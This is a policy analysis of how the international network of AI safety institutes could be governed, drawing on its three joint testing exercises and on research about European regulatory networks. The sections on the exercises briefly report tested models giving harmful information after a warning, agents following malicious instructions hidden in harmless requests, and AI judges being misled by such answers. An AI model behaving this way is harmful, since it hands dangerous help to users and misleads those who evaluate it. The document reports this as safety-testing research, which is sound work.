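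Narrowing the goal therefore made the network easier to govern, whether or not the members intended this. It also means the four conditions do not all favour the same form. Thin trust centred on one member favours leadership by the UK, while agreement on measurement favours shared governance or a separate body. The next guidance, on agents, will test how strong that agreement is. Guidance on how to test agents would probably be as easy to agree on as the July document. But if the members try to define which actions by an agent are unacceptable, they will be dealing with safety policy, on which they agree much less.

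## What the network does and the skills it needs in common

Provan and Kenis's fourth condition, after size, trust and goals, is the need for shared skills. A network needs more of them when its members' tasks depend closely on one another and when outsiders make demands on it. How much the institutes' network needs them depends on the task. Agreeing on a guidance document takes a good draft and patience, while a system for warning each other about dangerous incidents would need staff on call.

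### Six tasks, from loose links to tight ones

*Network Tasks and Accountability* (Saz-Carranza, Albareda and Federo, 2020) describes a scale that the public management scholar Robert Agranoff devised for public networks. It runs from networks that only exchange information to networks whose members formally commit to joint action. The body that runs a network tends to become larger and more complicated as the network moves towards joint action. The institutes' present and proposed tasks fit on a similar scale.

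| Task | What members need from each other | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Very little, since each uses what it finds helpful | Regular, at meetings and through shared software |
| Writing guidance | Agreement on a text | One best-practice document, in July 2026 |
| Running joint tests | Compatible settings, translations and scoring, all on time | Three exercises, in 2024 and 2025 |
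| Sharing findings on unreleased models | Secrecy, and the developer's goodwill | Between the UK and the US, not across the network |
| Warning of incidents | Fast reports, and someone ready to act on them | Proposals only |
| Recognising each other's results | Confidence in tests that they did not run | No public scheme |

If Singapore releases a piece of testing software, Canada can adopt it or ignore it, and a delay hurts nobody. If France accepted a South Korean test of a model instead of running its own, France would inherit any mistake in the test, and French officials would have to answer for it. Joint tests fall between these extremes. They are also the best documented part of the network's work, because the members published reports on both how they ran the tests and what they found.

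### The first exercise: three testers, one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024, with comments from other members. They used three public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school maths problems, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, and MMMLU covers fourteen languages. The members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy to show differences between good models, but used them because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

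On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 in the British one and 89.9 in the Singaporean one. The teams then exchanged their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that the scores differed because they had set different limits on how long the model could reason and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

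On SQuAD 2.0, the teams deliberately used different prompts. Scores on this benchmark combine precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. The American team gave detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. The other two teams gave basic instructions. Singapore got 77.5 with four examples in its prompt, and the UK got 73.3 with none. All three scores are correct measurements of the same model with different amounts of help, so a network that wants a single score has to decide how much help to give.

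Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and far worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team gave the model worked examples in English for every language, and the members concluded that native speakers could help them test more fairly.

Technical experts from the three institutes met every week to compare notes. Each team wrote down its settings, and they tried two sets of testing software, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Three teams could manage this with no one in charge because each could read the others' code.

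### The second exercise: ten languages

Singapore led the next exercise, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates to February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, every member except the United States. The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which the United States may have joined, since *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* lists the country as absent only from the third exercise.

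The members tested two models with freely available weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore ran the tests in all nine and in English. Australia and Japan repeated some of them on their own systems to see whether the computing environment changed the results.

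People and a third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable. One tested model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to get round them. The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. Often a model began with a warning but gave the harmful information anyway, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning. Members therefore could not leave the judging to software, and no institute employs native speakers of all ten languages.

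Even native speakers need instructions about which country to translate and judge for. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian law and the experience of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the prompt could not test for infringement under Canadian law.

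Singapore did most of the coordinating. It ran trials to choose the settings, wrote the guide for the human judges, built a calculator so that everyone calculated scores the same way, and analysed the results. The other members argued over borderline answers and added a "not applicable" label for answers that made no sense. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most of the results come from a single run and that most languages had few human judges, so the scores are only indicative.

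### The third exercise: AI agents

The last exercise was the largest. It was scheduled for April to July 2025, according to Korea AISI. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how nine members, again without the United States, divided it into two parts.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents had to use simulated software tools to complete 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. The French institute supplied an existing set of tasks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud and the tools for them.

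Translation was harder this time because the members had to translate about 1,000 tools as well as about 1,200 tasks. If a translator changes a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety. The members checked for these mismatches by hand and still missed some.

One agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of cases on average and the other in about 23 percent. The two AI judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The Canadian team noticed that both agents looked safer in Farsi than in English when a harmless request concealed a malicious instruction. The agents had often just failed to carry out the instruction, which was not apparent from the scores alone. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

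In their own variations, France changed the AI judge's instructions and tried a different model, and South Korea varied the model's size and its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's judgements of the English answers.

The UK led the cybersecurity part. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models on 119 hacking puzzles, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. The three testers first ran an identical baseline, with ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Each then changed some settings. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and neither a new prompt nor removing one tool made a significant difference.

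The testers also found faults in the tests. One puzzle directed the agents to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and four of one agent's ten attempts failed because of it. Signs of technical faults, such as a missing file or a network error, appeared in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. The agents could often have found a way round these faults, but a low score may partly reflect a broken test, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out.

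The Americans did contribute indirectly, because the UK's part of the exercise used a version of the Cybench benchmark that CAISI had built and published. A member can therefore supply a shared skill without taking part, as long as it keeps publishing.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later published exercise by the network, but there has been at least one smaller follow-up. In the third exercise, members had seen that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, and Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) studied this problem together. Two institutes can arrange such a test between themselves, and the other members can read the result.

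### Who coordinated the tests

| Exercise | Leader | Members that ran models | Coordinating work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | US, UK and Singapore | US, UK, Singapore | Weekly meetings, comparing settings, sharing code and logs |
| Second, languages | Singapore | Singapore, with repeats by Australia and Japan | Choosing prompts, translation rules, guide for judges, scoring, analysis |
| Third, fraud and leaks | Singapore | Singapore, France, South Korea | All of the above, and matching tasks to translated tools |
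| Third, cybersecurity | UK | UK, EU, Australia | Common baseline, shared software, dividing up the analysis |

Coordination became more centralised as the tests grew. Three teams managed the first exercise together as equals, but with nine members and up to ten languages, one institute at a time set the rules and the others followed them. That institute acted as a lead organisation, but only for the length of a project. Singapore took a leading part in all three exercises and has done more of this coordination than the UK, although the UK has more documented ties with other members.

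The leaders could not have done the work alone, because Kenya's Kiswahili speakers and Canada's Farsi speakers are hard to replace. A leader in this network therefore needs to organise others' expertise more than it needs the most expertise itself.

### How the members wrote their guidance

Writing the first best-practice document took far less coordination than running a joint test, partly because one member had already written much of what the others needed. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the consensus reached in San Diego two months earlier reflected much of the American centre's work, including its draft best practices for automated tests. According to UK AISI, the July guidance builds on that American publication, NIST AI 800-2, and adds advice for outside evaluators, such as how to get a model to perform at its best.

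The guidance covers four stages of an evaluation: choosing an objective and suitable tests, making results comparable, improving the model's performance on the test, and running the evaluation with proper records. Several of these stages correspond to problems that arose in the joint exercises. For instance, the teams that disagreed over GSM8K had used different output limits and methods of extracting answers, and the guidance covers settings and scoring criteria under comparability.

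The document came out about seven months after the San Diego meeting. It made sense to divide the unsettled questions among separate papers by Singapore, Canada and France, since a paper by one institute does not need the approval of the other nine.

The weakness is that the members relied on an American text. A member that supplies the first draft has more influence over the result than its single vote suggests, although the others can still refuse to agree. The American centre may also stop supplying drafts, because it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. The next document, on agents, will probably need a new first draft, and the UK and Singapore have the most relevant experience from the third exercise.

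### Members with very different means

The members' budgets were far apart from the start. The Centre for Future Generations compared several of them in 2024.

| Member | Money | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £100 million | Initial investment, with a promise to keep yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030 |
| EU | €46.5 million | Setting up the AI Office |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years of funding |
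| Singapore | S$50 million | A 2022 grant to the centre that became its institute |
| US | $10 million | One year |

These sums cover different periods, and Canada's is only C$10 million a year. They are also two years old, and some will have changed, but they explain much about the early division of labour. The centre could not give a clear figure for Japan or France for the same period.

NIST's fact sheet on the 2024 launch shows a similar spread in members' funding pledges for research on AI-generated content. South Korea committed $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year through its national science agency. The members agreed on a list of research topics, but each paid for its own projects, so those with money chose which projects to pursue.

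Staff numbers are just as uneven. The EU AI Office has more than 125 staff, though many of them enforce the AI Act rather than test models. According to the Australian government, Australia had no working institute at the time of the third exercise and relied on outside researchers to take part, including some from its national science agency.

Members also differ in their access to models, and funding does not guarantee it. The EU can demand access by law, while the UK, though well funded, depends on American companies and the White House. The joint exercises avoided this problem because members used models with freely available weights for nearly all the tests. When they used closed models, they were studying methods rather than confidential information.

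Leadership has not depended on a large budget. Singapore coordinated more of the testing than the EU or the US, which had more money or better access to models. The UK has contributed leadership and tools, including Inspect and HiBayES, a statistical package that members used to separate the effects of different settings in the cybersecurity tests. Kenya and Canada contributed mainly languages, annotation and analysis. This work matters, but neither country has led an exercise.

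The UK and Singapore currently supply most of the shared skills, with important contributions from the US. Each government pays for its own contribution and can withdraw it at any time. The US went from jointly leading the first exercise to being absent from the third in less than a year, and nothing prevents another member from doing the same.

### What European regulators' networks suggest

The EU offers many more cases than the institutes do. Its national regulators cooperate through dozens of networks in medicines, energy, banking, policing and other fields. *The Governance of Goal-Directed Networks and Network Tasks* (Salvador Iborra, Saz-Carranza and colleagues, 2018) studies all 37 of the regulatory networks then in operation to find out why some have elaborate administrative bodies and others very simple ones.

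Salvador Iborra, in the doctoral thesis *Holding the Stick at Both Ends*, sets out the method. The researchers read each network's statutes and recorded 16 features of its administrative body, such as whether it had an executive board and whether members could decide by majority vote. They did not simply count the features, because some reveal more than others. Instead they used an item response model, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, and which takes this form:

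log-odds that body *n* has feature *j* = α<sub>j</sub>(ξ<sub>n</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>)

Here ξ<sub>n</sub> is the complexity of the body, β<sub>j</sub> is high for features that only complex bodies tend to have, and α<sub>j</sub> measures how sharply the feature separates complex bodies from simple ones. The most informative feature was whether the executive board appoints the director. On this measure, a complex body has several decision-making units and gives individual members few chances to block a decision.

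The energy regulators' agency, ACER, came out as the most complex. It has a board of national regulators, an administrative board that supervises the budget and appoints the director, and a board of appeal. The European Police College came out as the simplest, with a single board of the heads of the national police colleges.

The results depended strongly on what a network did. The networks that set rules almost certainly had less complex bodies, contrary to what Salvador Iborra had expected. The model put the probability that they had more complex bodies at less than 1 percent. That probability was about 95 percent for networks that enforce rules or can punish their own members. Other executive tasks made no clear difference.

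Salvador Iborra argues that members worry more about new rules than about how existing ones are applied. A new rule may turn out badly for one of them, and nobody knows in advance which, so they keep the power to block it. Applying existing rules is routine but takes staff, so members are more willing to delegate it.

The study also found weak evidence that networks whose members already cooperated closely had more complex bodies. This may mean that members need some trust before they give up their vetoes, but the evidence comes from only seven networks, each of which had an older voluntary network alongside the official one.

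The evidence is limited because the data describe 2011 and the method cannot show whether tasks shape the administrative body or the body attracts tasks. The tasks and other factors explained only about a quarter of the differences in complexity. The researchers also treated all 37 networks as having an administrative body of some kind, so the study cannot show whether a network needs one.

Saz-Carranza and colleagues used the same 37 networks for a qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) of those that enforce rules. Nine did, including the European Medicines Agency and the three networks for banks, insurers and securities markets. All of the nine except the medicines agency had a board of appeal, an independent panel that companies can turn to if they think a decision is wrong. In the medicines agency, representatives of the European Parliament vote in the main assembly. None of the other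 28 networks had a board of appeal. Six of the nine combined a board of appeal with a strong executive board that helps set the budget and with independent experts in the assembly.

The QCA included combinations even if they appeared in only one network, so its perfect consistency scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The contrast over boards of appeal is still striking, and understandable. A company that loses permission to sell a product will want to appeal, whereas nobody needs to appeal against a training course or an exchange of information.

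Saz-Carranza and colleagues also describe two networks that began from nearly identical proposals. During the negotiations, the energy regulators gained enforcement powers and an elaborate structure, while the telecoms regulators ended up with a slim body that mostly shares information. Governments apparently bargained over tasks and structure together.

The institutes' network writes guidance and does not enforce rules, so it belongs with the simpler European networks. If the institutes set up an administrative body, it should probably be small, decide by consensus and have no board of appeal. Members would have little reason to accept majority voting on documents that may affect them in ways they cannot foresee. The United States would have the least reason, because the AI Office regulates its companies.

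The comparison is not exact, because the European networks' rule-setting consists largely of advice on EU law, while the institutes' guidance is not binding. The institutes have less at stake, so they might care less about who drafts what. They would probably care much more if a new task made one member's decisions binding in another country.

### What new tasks would add

An incident warning system would be the first task to require speed. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes one for advanced AI, modelled on how regulators watch for danger in the financial system. It would need a standard form for reports, written procedures for whom to alert and when, a body to receive reports and another to assess them. The paper also recommends running drills, such as a simulated attempt to steal from an AI company through its own internal agent, and recording how long people take to sort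 the reports and how many act on the advice.

The paper assigns the technical assessment to CAISI and assumes that the big companies would comply, which is optimistic even for one country. Ten countries would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and keep someone available across time zones from Nairobi to Canberra. The network would have to issue warnings without waiting for all ten members to approve the wording.

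Recognizing each other's results would require less speed and more checking. In the first exercise, two capable teams using the same model, questions and examples got scores 6.5 points apart, and they found the cause only by sharing their code. Before one member relied on another's result, the two would need to agree on settings, periodically test the same model to check that their results were still similar, and have a way to settle disputes. A company that lost customers in several countries because of one institute's test would also want a right of appeal, which companies have in nearly all the European networks that enforce rules.

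The table sets out the shared skills for each task and who supplies them.

| Task | Shared skills | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Arranging meetings, maintaining testing software | The UK as coordinator, meeting hosts, the owners of Inspect and Moonshot |
| Writing guidance | First drafts, collecting comments, recording what everyone accepts | The US for the first document, with the UK coordinating |
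| Running joint tests | Test design, translation rules, guides for judges, checks for faults, joint analysis | Mainly Singapore and the UK, with language skills from all the participants |
| Sharing findings on unreleased models | Secure storage, terms with developers, judging what could do harm if it leaked | The UK and the US, for their own exchanges |
| Warning of incidents | A common definition and form, staff on call, rapid assessment, rules on whom to alert, drills | No one |
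| Recognising results | Agreed settings, regular comparisons between testers, settling disputes, hearing appeals | No one |

The need for shared skills is low for exchanging methods and writing guidance, and moderate for joint tests, where a few members have supplied skills the others lacked. It would be high for warnings and recognition. No single member now has the skills for either task, and both would need permanent staff whom all ten governments were willing to rely on.

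## Member-run, led by one institute, or run by a secretariat

Members of the institutes' network have written guidance and run three joint exercises without a secretariat, so some of them must have been doing a secretariat's work. The UK has officially coordinated the network since December 2025. If the UK makes the main decisions, the network already has a lead organisation. If it only arranges meetings and collects comments, the ten members still run the network together, and giving control to a lead organisation or a secretariat would be a big change.

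### What the UK does as coordinator

The UK government gave no term, budget or powers when it announced the role, and there do not seem to be any public terms of reference. Judging by UK AISI's February post, the term is probably a single year. The two people quoted in the government's announcement described the job rather differently. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised that the UK would "lead from the front". Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director at the time, said the focus would be on supporting partners as they develop practical tests.

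The British institute probably pays for the network's secretarial work out of its own budget. Before the 2024 launch, according to Adan and colleagues, the network needed no dedicated funding because individual members and their governments did this work and paid for it directly. The British and American institutes organised meetings, passed information between members and advised newer institutes. The US Departments of State and Commerce helped with the San Francisco meeting. There is no public sign of a shared budget since the launch.

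Judging by who has made the decisions in practice, the UK is not clearly in charge. An American draft became the basis of the first guidance, and Singapore has coordinated more of the joint testing. The guidance came out under the name of the whole network, although in April 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, had spoken as if it were a British product. She told reporters that the UK would publish best practice on evaluating models in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

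This looks like shared governance with a convener. Van den Oord and colleagues found networks under shared governance that appointed a manager, divided leadership roles among members or set up a steering group. They also found lead organisations that were temporary and had only provisional authority, which fairly describes Singapore's role during a joint exercise.

This judgement could be wrong, because the members decide most things in private. If the UK chose the subjects and the others only approved them, the UK would be a lead organisation whatever its title. A change of coordinator in 2027 would be good evidence for shared governance, while the UK staying on for several years would strengthen the case for calling it the leader.

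### Proposals for a secretariat

Researchers at three think tanks proposed more formal arrangements just before the launch, but the members do not seem to have adopted any.

In its report *Weaving a Safety Net*, summarised in *Safer together*, The Future Society called for a central body to align research agendas, standardise evaluations, manage the admission of new members, raise money and represent the network abroad, among other duties. It compared three ways to provide such a body but did not choose among them.

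- **A rotating secretariat.** Members take turns, as in the G7 group of large democracies. This shares out both the burden and the influence, and each host brings its own expertise. But priorities may shift with every host, and knowledge gets lost at each handover.
- **A permanent secretariat in one country.** It can plan for the long term and make use of the host's facilities and contacts. The danger is that the host dominates the agenda, or that other members think it does.
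- **A secretariat inside an international organisation**, such as the United Nations or the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that coordinates economic policy. This brings legitimacy, legal protections and a way to share costs, for example in proportion to GDP. It could also bring slow procedures, pressure to spend less time on the most advanced AI, and more difficulty in getting companies to share models.

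Adan and colleagues, writing for IAPS, suggested a smaller office. Officials from the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would hold permanent seats, and one to three other members would join them in turn. The office would relieve the institutes that were informally keeping projects going and give outsiders one point of contact. They did not want it to become an independent centre of power, at least in the early stages, and they expected more of the seats to rotate as other institutes matured.

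CSIS was more concerned with who leads the network than with a secretariat. It argued that consensus makes collective action difficult, that a single leader may seem unfair, and that a rotating leader can be ineffectual and favour its own interests. It proposed giving members influence in proportion to the time, money and expertise they contribute, and expected this to make the US and the UK leaders. It also urged the US to seek leadership, partly because the network would shape practices that mainly affect American companies. Other members may want to bear in mind that Microsoft, one of those companies, paid for the report, though that does not make the argument wrong.

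These proposals do not line up neatly with the three forms of governance.

| Proposal | Who would do the work | Closest form |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating secretariat | Each member in turn | Shared governance if the host only organises; a temporary lead organisation if it sets the agenda |
| Permanent secretariat in one country | An office with its own staff, or one member's institute | A separate administrative body if the staff answer to all members; a lead organisation if they answer to one |
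| Secretariat inside the UN or OECD | That organisation's staff | A separate administrative body, though its host has other purposes |
| IAPS's small secretariat | British and American officials, with one to three others | A small leading group, between shared governance and a lead organisation |
| CSIS's leadership by contribution | Probably the US and the UK | A lead organisation, but with two leaders |

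Who can hire and dismiss an office's director matters more than where the office is, as the second row shows. The World Bank, which *Safer together* gives as its example of a permanent body in one country, has its own staff and a board of member governments. An office of the same size inside the British institute would instead make the UK the lead organisation.

### The case for each form

Shared governance has worked for what the members have tried so far. It costs little and requires no government to accept another's authority. It also copes well when a member loses interest, since the other nine kept testing without the US. However, fewer than a third of the pairs of members have a documented tie, ten members is slightly too many for this form, and much of the work has drifted to the UK and Singapore, as Provan and Kenis predict.

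**A lead organisation** would put someone clearly in charge of that work. The UK is the obvious candidate. It has the most ties with other members, and according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), other countries often had British help setting up their institutes. The theory also favours a leader where trust is thin and centres on one member. But in the theory, a leader is most useful when members would not otherwise agree on what to do, and these members agree fairly well about measurement. Choosing a leader for the testing would also be awkward, since Singapore has done more of it than the UK.

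**A separate secretariat** could hire the people whom the joint work needs and would belong to no single government. It could keep the translations, settings and scoring guides from one exercise to the next, so each new leader would not have to start again. However, ten governments would have to agree to pay for it, and writing guidance and running an occasional joint test would hardly keep a large staff busy. Members would also need to trust each other enough to supervise it together.

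The next table compares these points with the conditions in Provan and Kenis's theory. Each condition has three levels, such as low, moderate and high, and each number is how many levels the network is from the one that suits each governance form.

| Condition | The network now | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Separate administrative body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Thin, centred on the UK | 2: needs trust between most pairs | Match | 1: needs a moderate amount |
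| Size | Ten, a moderate number | 1: slightly too many | Match | Match |
| Agreement on goals | Moderately high on measurement | 1: needs high agreement | 1: suits less agreement | Match |
| Skills for guidance | Low need | Match | 1: suits a greater need | 2: suits a much greater need |
| Skills for joint tests | Moderate need | 1: suits a lower need | Match | 1: suits a greater need |
| Skills for incident warnings | High need | 2: suits a much lower need | 1: suits a lower need | Match |

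Drazin and Van de Ven's distance measure gives a rough score for fit, with lower scores meaning a better fit. For shared governance and guidance, the gaps are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the distance is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 0), or about 2.4.

| Work | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Separate administrative body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Joint tests | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Incident warnings | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

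On this reading, a lead organisation best suits the network's present work, and a separate body best suits incident warnings. Shared governance, which the members use, scores lowest every time. The scores depend on judgements, though, and changing two of those judgements can reverse the result.

The scores depend partly on how trust is measured. Writing guidance requires so little trust that every pair of institutes may already have enough. If trust is rated high for that purpose, shared governance scores 1.4, a separate body 2.2 and a lead organisation 2.4. This probably explains why the present arrangement has produced useful guidance despite its poor score.

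The other is what the members need to agree about. The table uses their agreement on measurement, but a system for warning each other about incidents needs a common view of what counts as dangerous. That is closer to safety policy, where agreement is moderately low. With that change, a lead organisation scores 1.0 for warnings and a separate body 1.4, so the case for a separate body looks weaker for warnings, where it had seemed strongest. Neither form would be a comfortable choice, because members that disagree about which incidents matter will have trouble instructing a separate body and may not follow a lead organisation.

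Another problem is that the measure penalises a surplus. A lead organisation loses points for guidance because the members agree more, and need less skill, than the form is meant for, but neither would make a leader fail. The real drawback is that members would give up control unnecessarily, which governments probably mind more than charities do. The theory also assumes that a suitable leader exists and that the others will accept it, which is the weakest part of the case for a lead organisation here.

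### Networks that have changed form

Provan and Kenis expect networks to move from shared governance towards a leader or a separate body and seldom to move back. Van den Oord and colleagues found 29 studies on how governance changes over time, but only a few trace a network from one form to another.

The closest parallel to a network of AI safety institutes is the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), whose members are public bodies in different countries, each with a legal mandate from its own state. Lacatus (2022), in *Regulatory networks and regional human rights governance*, studied it as an intermediary in the protection of human rights. According to van den Oord and colleagues, ENNHRI began as an informal network that its members governed together, then had a lead organisation, and more recently acquired a separate administrative body. Provan and Kenis predict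 this sequence.

The members have still kept some control. ENNHRI reports that they elected a new chair, Tena Šimonović Einwalter, at their General Assembly in Brussels on 4 November 2026. The AI safety institutes could also have permanent staff and a chair elected by the members. But human rights institutions are independent of their governments, so they can commit themselves to a network without a minister's approval, which an AI safety institute usually can't do.

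European telecoms regulators also moved towards more formal governance as their network aged. In *The Development of the Governance of Regulatory Networks*, Saz-Carranza, Longo and Iborra (2014) traced this mainly to tension between the national regulators and the European Commission, a powerful outsider. The Commission's evaluations set off the tension, which drew the regulators together, though there was also friction among them. Saz-Carranza and colleagues note that this is a single case.

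The institutes have no equivalent of the Commission, since no outside body evaluates their network or has power over all ten governments. American restrictions on AI models may have pushed some of the other members closer together in 2026, but pressure from a fellow member's government is more likely to split a network than to unite it. So the members have less reason than the telecoms regulators had to formalise their arrangements, and they may not do so just because the network gets older.

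Networks can also become less centralised. Owen and Currie studied how a healthcare network repaired trust in *Beyond the crisis* (2022). Van den Oord and colleagues report that the network began with a lead organisation alone and, after two periods of repair, ended with a mixture of leadership by one organisation and shared governance. The case suggests that damaged trust need not push a network towards stronger central control. After the dispute over British access to American models in September 2026, the institutes might do better to repair relations than to look for a stronger leader.

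Another network in the review, studied by Mitterlechner, began with no governance, then adopted a loose form of shared governance, and finally combined shared governance with a lead organisation. In a second, a community network that Provan and colleagues studied in 2011, the members formed a separate body only after they had come to see themselves as a group with a common problem and a recognised solution. That body then built up cooperation and information sharing. The institutes have a common problem and the beginnings of an agreed solution for measurement, but they are much further from an agreed solution for safety policy.

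In these cases, members usually started with a loose arrangement and added structure later, although a network for adapting to rising sea levels began with a central group and became more decentralised. None of the cases proves that the change of form made the network more effective.

### Who would control a separate body

People often recommend a separate body because it is neutral. Van den Oord and colleagues found studies that support this, but they add that a neutral body can still be powerful. If one office coordinates all the main activities, power is concentrated among the few people who run it.

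Governments and members also compete to shape the secretariat. *The power dynamics of mandated network administrative organizations*, by Saz-Carranza, Salvador Iborra and Albareda, follows the administrative bodies of two networks that public policy had required their members to form. The two bodies developed differently, and the study attributes the difference to power, meaning how much the members depended on each other and how much the members and the network as a whole depended on outsiders. These dependencies came partly from the sector in which the network worked.

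The comparison is loose because nobody has required the institutes to form a network, but it helps to look at who depends on whom. Several members depend on American companies for models to test, and those companies are sensitive to pressure from the White House. The US could therefore strongly influence the design of a secretariat even if it contributed little money or work. For example, it could make clear that an office under another government's control would never see an unreleased model. Members that rely on their partners' evaluations, such as Japan, would be in a weak position to object. Kenya's position would be weaker still, although the others need its language skills for joint tests.

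The members can limit this influence by having the office do work for which nobody depends on the US. That includes keeping records, organising joint tests on models with freely available weights, and drafting guidance, but not handling companies' confidential information. The 37 European regulatory networks offer some support for this approach, since members kept tighter control over bodies that set rules than over those that enforced them.

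### Speed, standing and one government's politics

Every network has to balance efficiency against inclusion, its standing with members against its standing with outsiders, and flexibility against stability. With each choice, the institutes must also decide how much to depend on one member's government.

Shared governance is slow, but this is not yet a serious problem. All ten members have to accept a text, and the first guidance took months. A lead institute could have published sooner, but a document that some members had not approved would have been less useful as an international standard, and it might have left out the members with the least capacity. An incident warning would be useless if it took months, so the members would have to let someone act before they had all agreed.

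The present arrangement gives the network weak standing with outsiders. An AI company or a UN official who wants the network's view has no office to ask and will probably ask the British institute, but British ministers have policies of their own. Kendall said in April that the UK would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, to help shape a technology that the US and China dominate. That policy is reasonable for the UK but awkward for the coordinator of a network that includes the US. Her examples also left out Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and included Germany, which belongs to the network only through the EU. A coordinator that also pursues its own coalition may find it hard to persuade the other nine members that it speaks for them.

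Shared governance gives the members a lot of flexibility. They changed the network's name and aims within about a year, and a member can miss one exercise and join the next. But they lack a reliable shared record of their work. Whoever led an exercise holds most of the guides for human judges, translated prompts and lists of faults from past tests. If Singapore's priorities changed, the next leader might have to redo much of this work.

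The American institute's recent history shows the danger of depending on one government. If the members had taken CSIS's advice in 2024, the US and the UK would have led the network. Within two years the American institute had changed its name twice, stayed away from a joint exercise and stopped publishing research. Some of that could have happened to any institute after an election. CSIS also said that members should earn leadership by contributing, and under that rule the US would have lost its place and Singapore would have gained one. But it is difficult to demote a government that already leads, particularly when its companies make the most important models.

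Britain has been steadier, and its government has promised the institute stable funding until 2030, so a sudden loss of money seems unlikely. The institute's access to models is less secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but they describe this way of working as under threat and want the institute to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading companies. Coordinating the network could be one way to do that, since it doesn't require early access to models.

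*Safer together* warns that if institutes specialise and each relies on the others for part of its safety work, political tension between two governments could leave a gap that nobody is ready to fill. The same risk applies to relying on a coordinator. The simplest protection is for at least one other member to know how to do the UK's job as coordinator and to have copies of the records.

### Where a secretariat could be based

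A secretariat in the UK or the US would have experienced colleagues nearby, but its host would strongly influence it. Basing it inside an international organisation would reduce that risk but create others.

The OECD is a plausible host because it already works on AI and hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, which governments set up in 2020 to support the responsible use of AI. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), the relationship soon became an integrated partnership. This shows that hosting can work, but that a small initiative may not stay separate from a large host for long. The institutes' network is valuable partly because technical staff run it, and it could lose that character if it became one of many OECD programmes.

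Singapore and Kenya do not belong to the OECD. Singapore is the network's most active test coordinator, so it would be odd to give the network's records to an organisation in which Singapore has no vote. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), discussing who might host a secretariat for the AI summits, notes that China is also outside the OECD. That matters little while China is not a member of the network, but it would matter if the members wanted to bring in Chinese institutions.

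The UN does not have this problem, since nearly every country belongs to it. On 23 November 2026 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent overseers will need people who can test models, and the institutes have more of them than most UN bodies do, so the call strengthens the case for a formal link between the network and the UN.

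This is a weaker argument for moving the network to the UN. A UN secretariat could in principle serve only ten members, but other governments would have good reason to ask why they were not included, and a much larger membership would make agreement harder. Independent oversight is also a question of safety policy, and the ten already agree much less on policy than on measurement. *Safer together* recommends that the network work with the UN selectively to keep its independence and technical focus, which still seems right.

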